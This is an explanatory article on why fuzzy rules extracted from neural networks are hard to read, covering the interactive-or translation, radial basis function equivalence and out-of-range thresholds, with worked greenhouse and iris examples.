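# Why fuzzy rules extracted from neural networks are hard to read

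## What is a fuzzy rule, and why extract rules from a neural network?

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network into if-then rules that a person can read. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. A fuzzy rule is an if-then statement with vague conditions, such as "if the temperature is high and the soil is dry, then water a lot", where "high" and "dry" can be partly true. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, dates the first extraction method to 1988. It covers crisp rules, whose conditions are simply true or false, and leaves fuzzy rules to later work. Fuzzy rules are a smaller branch of the field with their own difficulty, which is that a set of them can reproduce a network perfectly without helping a reader understand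 it.

### The network

Most of the theory concerns feedforward networks with one hidden layer, in which numbers pass from the inputs through a row of hidden units to an output, with no loops. Suppose a grower has trained such a network to predict how much water a greenhouse bed needs, in litres per square metre, from the air temperature in degrees Celsius and the soil moisture in percent.

Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. It then passes the total through an S-shaped curve, here the logistic function $f(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The output unit multiplies each of these values by an output weight and adds the results to a bias of its own. For $n$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $H$ hidden units, the whole network is

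$$F(x) = b_o + \sum_{h=1}^{H} v_h \, f\!\left(b_h + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{hi}\,x_i\right),$$

where $w_{hi}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $h$, $b_h$ is that unit's bias, $v_h$ is its output weight and $b_o$ is the output bias. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with known right answers and shifts the weights and biases in the direction that shrinks the error.

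A network with one hidden unit is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the unit's weight on temperature is 0.2, its weight on moisture is −0.1 and its bias is −3. At 30 degrees and 35 percent moisture, the total is 6 − 3.5 − 3 = −0.5, which the logistic function turns into 0.38. With an output weight of 5 and an output bias of 2, the network outputs 5 × 0.38 + 2, or about 3.9 litres.

Even these few numbers take some thought to interpret. One more degree always adds 0.2 to the total, but its effect on the water depends on where the total already lies on the curve, and so on the moisture too. The grower also has no word for the 0.38. A larger network has many such units, each mixing all the inputs. Holena (2005), in *Extraction of Fuzzy Logic Rules from Data*, describes this form of knowledge as having a high "data fit" and a low "mental fit".

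### Fuzzy sets and their words

A fuzzy set contains each value to some degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either contains a value or does not. Zadeh (1973), in *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems*, uses the word "several" as an example. Among the whole numbers from 1 to 10, 5 and 6 belong to "several" with degree 1, 4 and 7 with degree 0.8, 3 and 8 with degree 0.5, and the others with degree 0. The function that gives each value its degree is called the membership function. For a continuous quantity such as age, this function is a curve. In Zadeh's example for "young", the degree is 1 up to age 25, then falls to 0.5 at 30 and 0.2 at 35.

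A linguistic term is a word, such as "several" or "young", attached to a fuzzy set. A person chooses the word. If somebody labelled the curve for "young" as "old" instead, every calculation would come out the same.

To combine degrees, Zadeh takes the smaller of the two for "and" and the larger for "or". For "not", he takes 1 minus the degree. Other formulas are also common. For example, *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks* (2026) uses the product $ab$ for "and" and $a + b - ab$ for "or".

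### From rules to an output

Back in the greenhouse, let the degree to which a temperature is "high" rise in a straight line from 0 at 15 degrees to 1 at 35, and let "low" be 1 minus that degree. Let soil moisture be "low" with degree 1 at 10 percent, falling in a straight line to 0 at 60 percent. Two rules will do:

- IF temperature is high AND soil moisture is low, THEN water is plentiful.
- IF temperature is low, THEN water is scant.

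The statements in the if-part of a rule are its conditions, or antecedents, and the then-part is its conclusion, or consequent. At 30 degrees and 35 percent moisture, the temperature is high to degree 0.75 and low to degree 0.25, and the moisture is low to degree 0.5. The if-part of the first rule therefore holds to degree min(0.75, 0.5) = 0.5, and that of the second to degree 0.25. These degrees are the firing strengths of the rules. If we used the product instead of the minimum, the first rule's firing strength would be 0.375.

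The next step depends on the type of rule. In a Mamdani rule, the conclusion is itself a fuzzy set labelled with a word, as in the two rules above. Suppose "plentiful" has degree 1 at 8 litres and 0.5 at 6 and 10, and "scant" has degree 1 at 2 litres and 0.5 at 0 and 4. A common procedure cuts each set off at the firing strength of its rule, which leaves 0.5 at 6, 8 and 10 litres and 0.25 at 0, 2 and 4. It then merges the two sets and takes the centre of gravity of the result, 13.5 / 2.25 = 6 litres. Turning a fuzzy set into a number is called defuzzification. *Efficiency Analysis of the Rule-Based Defuzzification Approach to Fuzzy Inference System* (Nasiboglu and Nasibov, 2025) points out that a Mamdani system does this only once, at the end.

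The name "fuzzy rule" goes back to work on a steam engine. In *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, first published in 1975, Mamdani and Assilian (1999) turned control rules that a human operator had stated in words into an automatic controller, which worked far better than they had expected. They started with the operator's words and supplied curves to represent them. Rule extraction works in the opposite direction, since someone has to find words for the curves a network produces.

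A Takagi–Sugeno–Kang (TSK) rule concludes with a number or a formula instead of a fuzzy set. A zero-order TSK rule concludes with a fixed number ("THEN water is 8"), and a first-order rule concludes with a linear formula in the inputs ("THEN water is 0.3 × temperature − 0.1 × moisture + 2"). Takagi and Sugeno (1985) introduced the first-order version in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control* and applied it to a water cleaning process and a steel-making converter.

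TSK systems usually average the conclusions by firing strength. For rules with conclusions $c_r$ and firing strengths $\beta_r$, the output is

$$y = \frac{\sum_r \beta_r c_r}{\sum_r \beta_r},$$

the formula that Kober and Babuška (2018), in *Lecture 2*, give for rules that conclude with a number. If the greenhouse rules conclude with 8 and 2 litres, the average is (0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 2) / 0.75 = 6 litres. It agrees with the Mamdani result only because the two output sets had the same shape. Some systems leave out the division and simply add, and the documentation of MathWorks, the company behind the MATLAB software, lists the weighted sum beside the weighted average. The sum here is 4.5 litres. A rule base that adds in this way is an additive fuzzy system.

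Without the division, a conclusion means something different. In an average of plain numbers, the output lies between the smallest and largest conclusions, so "water is 8" is a recommended amount that the other rules raise or lower. In a sum, 8 is only a contribution that other rules may add to or cancel, so no conclusion has to be close to any amount of water the system outputs.

Specialists differ on how readable TSK rules are. IEEE's reference page *Takagi-Sugeno model* says the model keeps the interpretability of fuzzy rule bases, while the textbook chapter *Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Systems* lists being less intuitive than Mamdani systems as a drawback. Both have a point, because a TSK rule still uses words in its if-part but not in its then-part.

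### Why people wanted rules

Neural networks predicted well, but nobody could see how they reached their predictions. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explained in more detail why people need to understand these models. Users want to check how a system makes decisions before they rely on it, especially in fields such as medical diagnosis. Scientists may want to learn from the model, because training can pick up relationships in the data that nobody had noticed. Sometimes it is enough to justify a single decision without fully describing the model.

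These purposes do not ask for the same thing. A grower who wants to check the network needs rules that match the network, mistakes included. A grower who wants to learn about greenhouses needs rules that match greenhouses. The field accordingly judges extracted rules by several measures:

- Accuracy is the share of new cases for which the rules give the right answer.
- Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the rules give the same output as the network.
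- Comprehensibility is how easily a person can inspect and understand the rules.

According to *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025), authors often use "fidelity" differently from the definition above, to mean agreement with the training data. A later section explains how to test fidelity.

Comprehensibility is the hardest of the three to measure, and most researchers measure size instead. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik called it problematic to measure and used the size of their decision trees as a stand-in. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) reports the number of clauses and their average length, which on one data set was 2.7 conditions, compared with 27.8 for an earlier method. Shorter rules are surely better, other things being equal, but a short rule can still be opaque. In an image recognition example from *Mechanistic Interpretability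 for Neural Networks* (2026), a rule classifies a picture as a kitchen if filter 54 of the network is active and filter 3 is not. The rule has only two conditions, but nobody can understand it without knowing what the two filters respond to.

Many algorithms learn rules or decision trees directly from data, but Craven argues for training a network first and extracting rules from it because networks generalise better on some problems. Experiments by Craven and Shavlik supported this at the time. On a heart disease data set, the networks classified 84.5% of new cases correctly, compared with 71.0% for C4.5, a standard tree-learning algorithm. Trees that imitated the networks classified 81.8% correctly and agreed with the networks on 94.1% of cases. *NeuroRule* (2026), which evolves rule sets to imitate a network, also finds that imitating the network can give better rules than fitting the original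 data, apparently because the rules pick up less of the noise.

### Exact translation and approximate extraction

Craven and Shavlik's trees and *NeuroRule*'s rule sets are approximate extractions, which are simpler models that imitate the network with some error. Many such methods feed the network inputs and fit rules to its outputs without using its internal structure, so they work on almost any network.

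An exact translation is a rule base that computes the same function as the network for every input. Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997) offered one for feedforward networks in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?* Their stated aim was for people to stop regarding networks as black boxes. The formula for $F(x)$ above suggests how this translation could work. A hidden unit's value lies between 0 and 1, as a firing strength does. The network multiplies each hidden unit's value by an output weight and adds the results, and an additive fuzzy system combines its firing strengths and conclusions in the same way. The if-part is the obstacle, because the weighted sum inside the logistic function is not a list of separate conditions on separate inputs. The next section shows how an operator called the interactive-or (i-or) overcomes this obstacle.

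A finite set of crisp rules with fixed numbers as conclusions cannot exactly reproduce the output of a logistic network, because the rules' output changes in steps while the network's changes smoothly.

Some methods fall between these two. Holena sketched an algorithm that first approximates a network, as closely as desired, by a function made of flat pieces, and then writes that function exactly as a formula of fuzzy logic. The computation required grows doubly exponentially (an exponential of an exponential), and Holena concluded that the algorithm was of no practical use without simplifications. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) starts from networks designed to correspond to logical formulas. If every unit meets a certain condition, the formula represents the network exactly. Otherwise, the method bounds the error. The same paper states that methods which extract rules after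 training leave an irreducible gap in fidelity. That is fair for the Boolean methods it lists, but not for all extraction after training, since the 1997 translation also starts from a trained network and leaves no gap.

An approximate extraction may be more useful than an exact translation, even when an exact one exists. Castro, Mantas and Benítez, who later extended the 1997 method, frame the choice using what Zadeh called the principle of incompatibility. Zadeh argued that as a system grows more complex, people become less able to make statements about it that are both precise and significant, until beyond some threshold the two almost exclude each other. Since an exact translation risks losing significance by keeping all the precision, people may give up some precision in the hope of getting a statement they can use.

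The principle is useful for understanding the trade-off, though it proves little about any particular network. Zadeh stated it informally, with economies and societies in mind, and it does not specify where the threshold lies. The greenhouse network, with its single hidden unit, is surely below that threshold. Whether a given set of exact rules is readable depends on how the translation affects the conditions, the conclusions, the number of rules and the words.

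### Four failures in one rule base

Suppose the grower's network now has five inputs, with light, air humidity and plant age added to the first two. In the training data the temperature runs from 10 to 35 degrees, the soil moisture from 5 to 60 percent and the water from 0 to 10 litres. An invented rule base for it might begin like this:

1. IF temperature is greater than approximately 61 i-or soil moisture is less than approximately −40, THEN −3.7.
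2. IF temperature is medium AND soil moisture is low, THEN 12.9.
3. IF temperature is high AND soil moisture is low, THEN 13.1.
4. And so on, up to rule 96.

Rule 1 contains a temperature that would kill the plants and a moisture level that cannot exist. All three conclusions are bare numbers, and the bed never received any of those amounts of water. Nobody will learn anything useful from reading 96 rules. On the grower's chart of membership functions, the curves for "medium" and "high" temperature peak only half a degree apart, at 27.4 and 27.9 degrees.

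## How does a trained network become a set of fuzzy rules?

A network with one hidden layer and an additive fuzzy system both output a weighted sum, so Benítez and colleagues could match the two sums term by term. Each pair of a hidden unit and an output becomes one rule. The unit's value is the rule's firing strength, and the weight from that unit to the output is its conclusion. A network with 10 hidden units and 3 outputs therefore becomes 30 rules, and every if-part appears three times with three different conclusions.

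### From a hidden unit to a rule

Suppose the grower adds a second hidden unit to the small greenhouse network. With $T$ for the temperature and $M$ for the soil moisture, the network is now

$$F(T,M) = 2 + 5\,f(0.2T - 0.1M - 3) - 2\,f(-0.1T + 0.1M + 0.5).$$

The second unit has a high value when the bed is cool and wet, and its negative output weight then reduces the amount of water. At 30 degrees and 35 percent moisture, the totals inside the two units are −0.5 and 1. The logistic function turns them into 0.378 and 0.731, and the output is 2 + 1.89 − 1.46 = 2.43 litres.

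A first translation takes one line per unit:

- IF 0.2T − 0.1M − 3 is greater than approximately 2.2, THEN 5.
- IF −0.1T + 0.1M + 0.5 is greater than approximately 2.2, THEN −2.

The logistic function is the membership function for "greater than approximately 2.2", so the firing strengths are the hidden units' values. The output bias becomes a third rule, which has no conditions, always fires with strength 1 and concludes 2. These rules reproduce the network exactly because they are the same formula with new names for its parts.

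The phrase "greater than" suits the curve because the curve always rises from left to right. Jang and Sun, in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control*, recommend curves of this shape for concepts such as "very large". The number 2.2 is a convention. Benítez and colleagues chose 0.9 as the degree that marks the threshold, and the logistic function reaches 0.9 where $e^z = 9$, which is at $z = \ln 9 \approx 2.197$. *Extraction of similarity based fuzzy rules from artificial neural networks* (Mantas, Puche and Mantas, 2006) uses 0.75 for a related set of rules. On the plain logistic curve, that choice would move the threshold to about 1.1 without changing any calculation. The word "approximately" is also very loose here, since a total of 0 is "greater than approximately 2.2" to degree 0.5.

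### Splitting the weighted sum

The grower has no intuition for a quantity like 0.2T − 0.1M − 3, which mixes degrees Celsius with percentages. A readable rule would have one condition about temperature and another about moisture. To write such a rule, we need an operator that combines the separate membership degrees $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ into $f(x+y)$.

The easiest way to find it is through odds. A degree $a$ has odds $a/(1-a)$, so 0.5 has odds of 1 and 0.9 has odds of 9. If $a = f(x)$, a line of algebra shows that these odds equal $e^x$. Since $e^{x+y} = e^x e^y$, adding two numbers inside the logistic function multiplies their odds outside it. With $a = f(x)$ and $b = f(y)$, the odds of $f(x+y)$ are therefore $ab/\big((1-a)(1-b)\big)$. Turning odds $o$ back into a degree with $o/(1+o)$ gives

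$$f(x+y) = \frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}.$$

The right-hand side is the interactive-or of $a$ and $b$. For more than two degrees, the products simply get longer:

$$a_1 \text{ i-or } \cdots \text{ i-or } a_n = \frac{a_1 \cdots a_n}{a_1 \cdots a_n + (1-a_1)\cdots(1-a_n)}.$$

Because the formula multiplies odds, the order of the degrees makes no difference, and a degree of 0.5, which has odds of 1, leaves the result unchanged. Two degrees equally far above and below 0.5 cancel. For example, 0.8 has odds of 4 and 0.2 has odds of 1/4, so together they give odds of 1, or a degree of 0.5. The formula is undefined only when one degree is exactly 0 and another is exactly 1, and the logistic function never reaches either value.

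We can now give each input its own condition. In the first unit, the temperature contributes $f(0.2T)$, which is the degree to which 0.2T is greater than approximately 2.2. Dividing by the weight turns this into "temperature is greater than approximately 11". The moisture has a weight of −0.1, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality, so its condition is "moisture is less than approximately −22". If we set the biases aside as constants for the moment, the rules are:

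- IF temperature is greater than approximately 11 i-or moisture is less than approximately −22 i-or (constant −3), THEN 5.
- IF temperature is less than approximately −22 i-or moisture is greater than approximately 22 i-or (constant 0.5), THEN −2.
- Always: 2.

Two of these thresholds lie far outside the input range, a defect that Castro, Mantas and Benítez tried to cure with a different operator in 2002. The arithmetic works all the same. For 30 degrees and 35 percent, the parts of the two longer rules have these values:

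| Rule | Part | Weighted value | Degree | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THEN 5 | temperature | 6 | 0.9975 | 403.4 |
| THEN 5 | moisture | −3.5 | 0.0293 | 0.0302 |
| THEN 5 | constant | −3 | 0.0474 | 0.0498 |
| THEN −2 | temperature | −3 | 0.0474 | 0.0498 |
| THEN −2 | moisture | 3.5 | 0.9707 | 33.12 |
| THEN −2 | constant | 0.5 | 0.6225 | 1.649 |

Multiplying the odds gives 0.607 for the first rule and 2.72 for the second. Converted to degrees, these odds are 0.607/1.607 = 0.378 and 2.72/3.72 = 0.731, the same values as the hidden units. The output is again 5 × 0.378 − 2 × 0.731 + 2 = 2.43 litres.

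### What the biases do

A hidden unit's bias contributes the same degree whatever the inputs are. In the first rule, the constant −3 has a degree of 0.047, which counts against the rule, so the other conditions have to outweigh it before the rule fires strongly. Mantas and colleagues write a bias as a separate condition. One of their rule bases contains the condition "−0.5 is approximately larger than 0", which is odd to read in a rule because it concerns a fixed number and not an input.

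The alternative is to fold the bias into the other conditions, but there is no single right way to do this. Adding the whole −3 to the temperature condition changes its degree to $f(0.2T - 3)$ and moves its threshold from 11 to 26 degrees, while the moisture threshold stays at −22 percent. Adding it to the moisture condition instead keeps the temperature threshold at 11 degrees and moves the moisture threshold to −52 percent. Splitting it evenly gives thresholds of 18.5 degrees and −37 percent. All these versions have the same firing strength for every input.

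So a grower who asks which temperature matters for this unit could get 11, 18.5 or 26 degrees as an answer, each from an exact translation. The threshold also depends on the temperature scale. If we rewrite the same network for Fahrenheit and leave the bias separate, the threshold is about 20 °F, or −7 °C. The network determines how much each extra degree adds to the total, but not the threshold in the sentence, which is the part a reader is most likely to remember.

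### Does the operator read naturally?

Benítez and colleagues argue that people already reason this way, for example when an editor weighs referees' reports on a paper. Suppose the editor scores each report from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). The i-or combines two scores of 0.7 into 0.84, because two favorable reports make a stronger case together than either makes alone. Two scores of 0.3 give 0.16, and one of each gives 0.5. A score of 0.5 has no influence on the result. If the editor combined the scores with "and" instead, one bad report would be enough to reject the paper, while with "or" one good report would be enough to accept it.

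Mantas and colleagues make the same case with the features of a car, such as safety, comfort and acceleration. The shortcomings reinforce one another, as do the advantages, and then the two groups compensate for each other. They call the operator the symmetric sum and class it as a uninorm, an operator of this general kind whose neutral value can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The neutral value is 1 for "and", 0 for "or" and 0.5 for the i-or.

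The comparison with referees is good but limited. Bayes' rule gives the same formula for combining two independent pieces of evidence about a question that starts at even odds. But referees all answer the same question on the same scale, so a score of 0.5 has an obvious meaning. In the greenhouse rules with a separate bias, the temperature condition has a degree of 0.5 at zero degrees Celsius because the weight times zero is zero, not because that temperature is neutral for plants.

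The name "interactive-or" can also mislead readers. At 30 degrees and 35 percent, the parts of the first rule have degrees of 0.998, 0.029 and 0.047, and the rule's firing strength is 0.378. A reader who took the operator for an ordinary "or" would use the largest degree and expect the rule to fire almost fully. One who took it for "and" would use the smallest and expect the rule to hardly fire at all.

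The i-or operator is no closer to "and" than to "or". Negating an "and" statement gives an "or" statement, as when "not (hot and dry)" becomes "not hot, or not dry". Negating an i-or statement gives another i-or statement, which is not true of any everyday English conjunction. This happens because replacing every $a$ with $1-a$ in the i-or formula changes the result to 1 minus its original value.

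Differences between high degrees are also deceptive. If the temperature falls from 30 to 20 degrees while the moisture stays at 35 percent, the degree of the temperature condition falls from 0.998 to 0.982. Most people would regard both as "true". Yet the condition's odds fall from about 403 to 55, and the rule's firing strength drops by about four fifths, from 0.378 to 0.076. To follow the rule, the grower would have to think in odds, which amounts to going back to the weighted sum.

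Mantas and colleagues tried to make the operator easier to read by sorting the conditions into two groups. They joined conditions whose degree is always above 0.5 with OR and those whose degree is always below 0.5 with AND, then put a compensation sign between the groups. This matches the arithmetic, but they had to attach the labels "OR" and "AND" to the words "larger" and "smaller", because each word is valid only inside its own group. They also pointed out that the 1997 rule base becomes hard to follow however one writes the operator, because every rule has one condition per input.

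Duch (2004), in *Uncertainty of data, fuzzy membership functions, and multi-layer perceptrons*, interprets a hidden unit without any special operator. A cinema might admit only people aged 16 or over, but the person at the door has to estimate ages by eye. Because the input to this crisp rule is uncertain, the chance that a person meets it rises smoothly with their estimated age. If the errors in the estimates follow a bell-shaped Gaussian curve, the logistic function matches this chance to within about 1%.

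On this reading, the first greenhouse unit tests whether 0.2T − 0.1M exceeds 3. At 30 degrees and 35 percent moisture, the measured value is 2.5, and there is roughly a 38% chance that the true value exceeds 3. Duch found the 1997 operator interesting but objected that it does not show why S-shaped functions are so important. Measurement error is a plausible explanation, and most readers are familiar with the idea. But this reading does not separate temperature from moisture in the weighted sum, so the grower still has to make sense of a quantity that mixes the two.

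The exactness of the 1997 translation is useful because any mistake in the rules is also a mistake in the network, and anything proved about the rules holds for the network too. But the proof works for any weights, so even an untrained network with random weights translates exactly into rules of the same form. The theorem alone therefore doesn't justify the hope that people would stop seeing networks as black boxes. That also requires evidence that a person can learn how a network behaves by reading its rules.

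### The earlier equivalence for radial basis function networks

Four years before, Jang and Sun (1993), in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, had proved an exact equivalence for a different kind of network. A hidden unit in a radial basis function network does not weigh and add its inputs. It measures how far they are from a centre, and its value is highest at the centre and falls off in every direction. With the usual Gaussian curve, a unit with centre $c$ and width $\sigma$ has the value

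$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sum_i (x_i - c_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\right) = \prod_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_i - c_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the unit splits into one bell-shaped condition per input, joined by the ordinary product form of "and". For a unit centred on 30 degrees and 20 percent moisture, with a width of 10, an input of 25 degrees and 25 percent satisfies "temperature is about 30" and "moisture is about 20" to degree 0.78 each. Their product, 0.61, is the value of the whole unit. The translation of the logistic function uses the same law of exponents, but the extra 1 in the denominator prevents a plain product and produces the i-or.

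A rule such as "IF temperature is about 30 AND moisture is about 20, THEN 7" is much easier to read than anything in the 1997 translation. It describes a region of the data and uses "and" in its usual sense. The rule is readable mostly because this type of network already compares inputs with typical cases, so Jang and Sun did not have to find a readable form for a weighted sum.

Their theorem has five conditions. There must be one rule per hidden unit, each rule must conclude with a constant, and the membership functions within a rule must be Gaussian curves of equal width. The rules must multiply degrees of membership, and both systems must produce the same kind of output, either a weighted sum or a weighted average. *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the curves need not be Gaussian as long as both systems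 use the same form. This cannot be right when there are two or more inputs and "and" means multiplication, because among smooth curves only an exponential turns a sum of squared distances into a product. The paper also describes a generalised version by Hunt and colleagues, which allows conclusions that are formulas and a different width for each input, so 10 degrees and 10 percentage points no longer have to count as the same distance.

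The more serious objection is that training can leave one word with two definitions. Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks"*, started from a fuzzy system with two inputs, two fuzzy sets on each, and four rules that shared these sets. They converted it to a network and considered what happens when training moves each hidden unit separately. The simplest fuzzy system that matches the trained network has eight membership functions instead of four. If one of the original sets was "hot", the same input now has two different definitions of "hot".

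Andersen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence needs a sixth condition, that no two rules share a membership function, which most fuzzy systems violate. As an alternative, they proposed keeping the centres on a grid during training so that rules can continue to share sets. Jang replied in print that the 1993 paper claimed only that the two systems compute the same output from the same input, and did not cover what happens during training. Both sides are right, but they address different questions. The theorem guarantees equal outputs, but it does not ensure that "hot" has one meaning throughout the rule base, which a reader also needs.

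### Equivalence by approximation, and newer networks

"Equivalence" can also refer to a much weaker result. Buckley, Hayashi and Czogala (1992), in *On the equivalence of neural networks and fuzzy expert systems*, proved that a fuzzy expert system can approximate any continuous feedforward network to any desired accuracy, and that a network can approximate such a system in turn. Wu and colleagues reserve "functional equivalence" for cases where two systems compute exactly the same function with relatively few parameters, because universal approximation usually requires a very large number.

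The details of the 1992 result make it even less useful for reading a network. In the construction in Buckley's *Approximation Paper*, the expert system receives a single fuzzy set, and the network's inputs are the degrees of membership in that set at a series of points. The greenhouse temperature and moisture, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, would become two heights on one membership curve. A rule of the form "IF X is A, THEN Z is C" would then contain no condition about temperature or moisture. The theorem establishes that each kind of system can imitate the other, but it doesn't provide a method for explaining a trained network.

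Many current networks replace the logistic function with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The i-or construction does not work for ReLU, because ReLU discards information that the operator would need. For example, the pairs (−1, 3) and (−5, 3) both become (0, 3) after ReLU, but the ReLU of their sums is 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second. An operator would have to return both 2 and 0 for the same inputs, which is impossible.

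Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026), in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, found an exact translation for ReLU networks using a different method. They assume that all weights and biases are fractions of whole numbers, map the network's values into the range from 0 to 1, and write each output as a formula in Rational Pavelka logic, a fuzzy logic with a constant for every fraction between 0 and 1. The translation covers networks with many layers, which the 1997 derivation does not. They study what such networks can express and do not claim that the formulas are readable. The weights and biases correspond to the logic's numerical constants, so a reader would still have to interpret the network's numbers.

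## Why do the conditions name values that no input takes?

The translation of the small greenhouse network contained the condition "moisture is less than approximately −22", although soil moisture cannot fall below 0 percent. Published rules have the same defect. Castro, Mantas and Benítez (2002), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks by Means of Fuzzy Rules*, discuss a rule from a network that classifies iris flowers. With the thresholds rounded, its if-part is:

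- IF sepal length is greater than approximately 22.9 i-or sepal width is not greater than approximately 137.5 i-or petal length is greater than approximately 14.0 i-or petal width is greater than approximately 17.9

The iris data set, a standard classification exercise, contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. The largest values are 7.9 cm for sepal length, 4.4 cm for sepal width, 6.9 cm for petal length and 2.5 cm for petal width. No flower has a measurement that reaches half of any threshold in the rule.

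### Small weights give large thresholds

As in the greenhouse rules, each threshold is 2.2 divided by the size of a weight, so dividing 2.2 by a threshold in the published rule recovers the size of the weight. For petal length, 2.2 / 14.0 gives a weight of 0.157 per centimetre. The word "not" marks a negative weight, so sepal width has a weight of −0.016. The last column below shows the size of each weight times the width of its input's range, which is the most that the input can change the hidden unit's total.

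| Measurement | Input range (cm) | Threshold (cm) | Weight per cm | Largest change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 4.3 to 7.9 | 22.9 | 0.096 | 0.35 |
| Sepal width | 2.0 to 4.4 | 137.5 | −0.016 | 0.04 |
| Petal length | 1.0 to 6.9 | 14.0 | 0.157 | 0.93 |
| Petal width | 0.1 to 2.5 | 17.9 | 0.123 | 0.29 |

Sepal width has by far the largest number in the rule, so a reader who skims for striking values will notice it, even though it hardly affects the network and matters far less than any other input.

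A threshold lies within the input's range only if the weight times the input's largest value is at least 2.2. That input could then raise the unit's output to 0.9 without a bias or any other input. Hidden units seldom depend that much on one input. Suppose that $n$ inputs contribute equally to a total of 2.2. Each one contributes $w_i x_i = 2.2/n$, so its threshold, $2.2/w_i$, equals $n x_i$. With 100 inputs, each threshold is 100 times the input's actual value.

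Networks can avoid this pattern if large weights of opposite sign cancel each other, but common training methods penalise large weights to keep the network from fitting noise. The penalty improves prediction but also pushes the thresholds further outside the range of the inputs.

Rescaling the data before training does not remove the problem either. In millimetres, the threshold for petal length would be 140 and the longest petal 69. Many people standardise their inputs by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If we rewrite the iris network in this way and leave the bias separate, the threshold is 14.0 cm above the average of 3.76 cm instead of 14.0 cm above zero, so it rises to about 17.8 cm.

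### One flower, worked through

A flower in the middle of the data has a sepal 5.8 cm long and 3.0 cm wide and a petal 4.35 cm long and 1.3 cm wide. These are the medians that *Machine Learning with R Cookbook (Second Edition)* prints for the four measurements. For this flower, the conditions have the following values:

| Condition | Weighted value | Degree | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length greater than approx. 22.9 | 0.557 | 0.636 | 1.746 |
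| Sepal width not greater than approx. 137.5 | −0.048 | 0.488 | 0.953 |
| Petal length greater than approx. 14.0 | 0.684 | 0.665 | 1.981 |
| Petal width greater than approx. 17.9 | 0.160 | 0.540 | 1.173 |

The odds multiply to 3.87, which gives a firing strength of 0.79 if the unit has no bias. Anybody who went by the words of the rule would have expected a much lower value. A petal of 4.35 cm is not longer than 14 cm, the conditions on sepal length and petal width look equally false, and only the condition on sepal width looks true. If we give each of the three false-looking conditions a degree of 0.01 and the true-looking one 0.99, the i-or returns a firing strength of 0.0001.

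The rule also fires for every other iris. A flower that combined the least favourable value of each measurement would give a firing strength of 0.63, and one that combined the most favourable values would give 0.89. The rule therefore adds between 63% and 89% of its conclusion to the output for every flower, and its if-part does not pick out a group to which the conclusion applies. A bias would shift these figures (with a bias of −1.3, the median flower would give 0.51), but it would not help a reader guess them from the thresholds.

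### The "almost one" condition

According to the formula, the degree of the sepal-width condition lies between 0.48 and 0.49 for every width in the data, so close to the i-or's neutral value that the condition has almost no influence on the rule. Castro and colleagues instead describe the degree as "almost one", which fits the condition's wording, since no sepal is close to 137.5 cm wide.

The gap comes from the shape of the curve. "Greater than approximately 137.5" would normally suggest a curve that stays near 0 for small widths and climbs steeply around 137.5. The curve in the rule starts at a degree of 0.5 at zero width and reaches 0.9 only at 137.5 cm. Between 2.0 and 4.4 cm, it is almost flat, at about 0.51 to 0.52. "Not" subtracts this from 1, which leaves a value just below 0.5. The phrase gives the threshold but not the steepness, which matters far more when the weight is small.

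The condition also has another correct wording. The greenhouse rules used "less than" for negative weights, and in that style the same condition becomes "sepal width is less than approximately −137.5". Both wordings describe the same curve, with the same degree of 0.49, although the first seems true of every flower and the second seems impossible.

Taking "almost one" literally would greatly change the result. With a degree of 0.99 for sepal width, the condition's odds would be 99 instead of 0.95, and the rule would fire at 0.998 for the median flower. Other readers will surely read the condition this way if the people who designed the method can.

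### When an unreachable value is harmless

Rules with crisp intervals can also contain impossible numbers, but they do little damage there. The lecture notes *Understanding the data* give rules for the same flowers from a neuro-fuzzy network called Feature Space Mapping, using rectangular functions instead of smooth curves. One rule assigns a flower to the species *Iris setosa* if its petal width is between −4.89 and 0.61 cm. Another assigns it to *Iris versicolor* if its petal length is between 0.66 and 4.90 cm and its petal width is between 0.65 and 1.51 cm. The rules misclassify 5 flowers.

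No petal has a negative width, so a reader can delete the lower limit of −4.89 and read the first rule as "petal width below 0.61". The lower limit of 0.66 cm for petal length is also unnecessary, because the shortest petal measures 1.0 cm. Deleting these limits changes nothing because every flower in the data satisfies them.

A distant threshold in an i-or rule is different, because it encodes a weight. Deleting the condition "petal length is greater than approximately 14.0" as impossible would remove the input with the largest effect. Treating it as false would be worse, because that would give it a degree near 0, which counts strongly against the rule.

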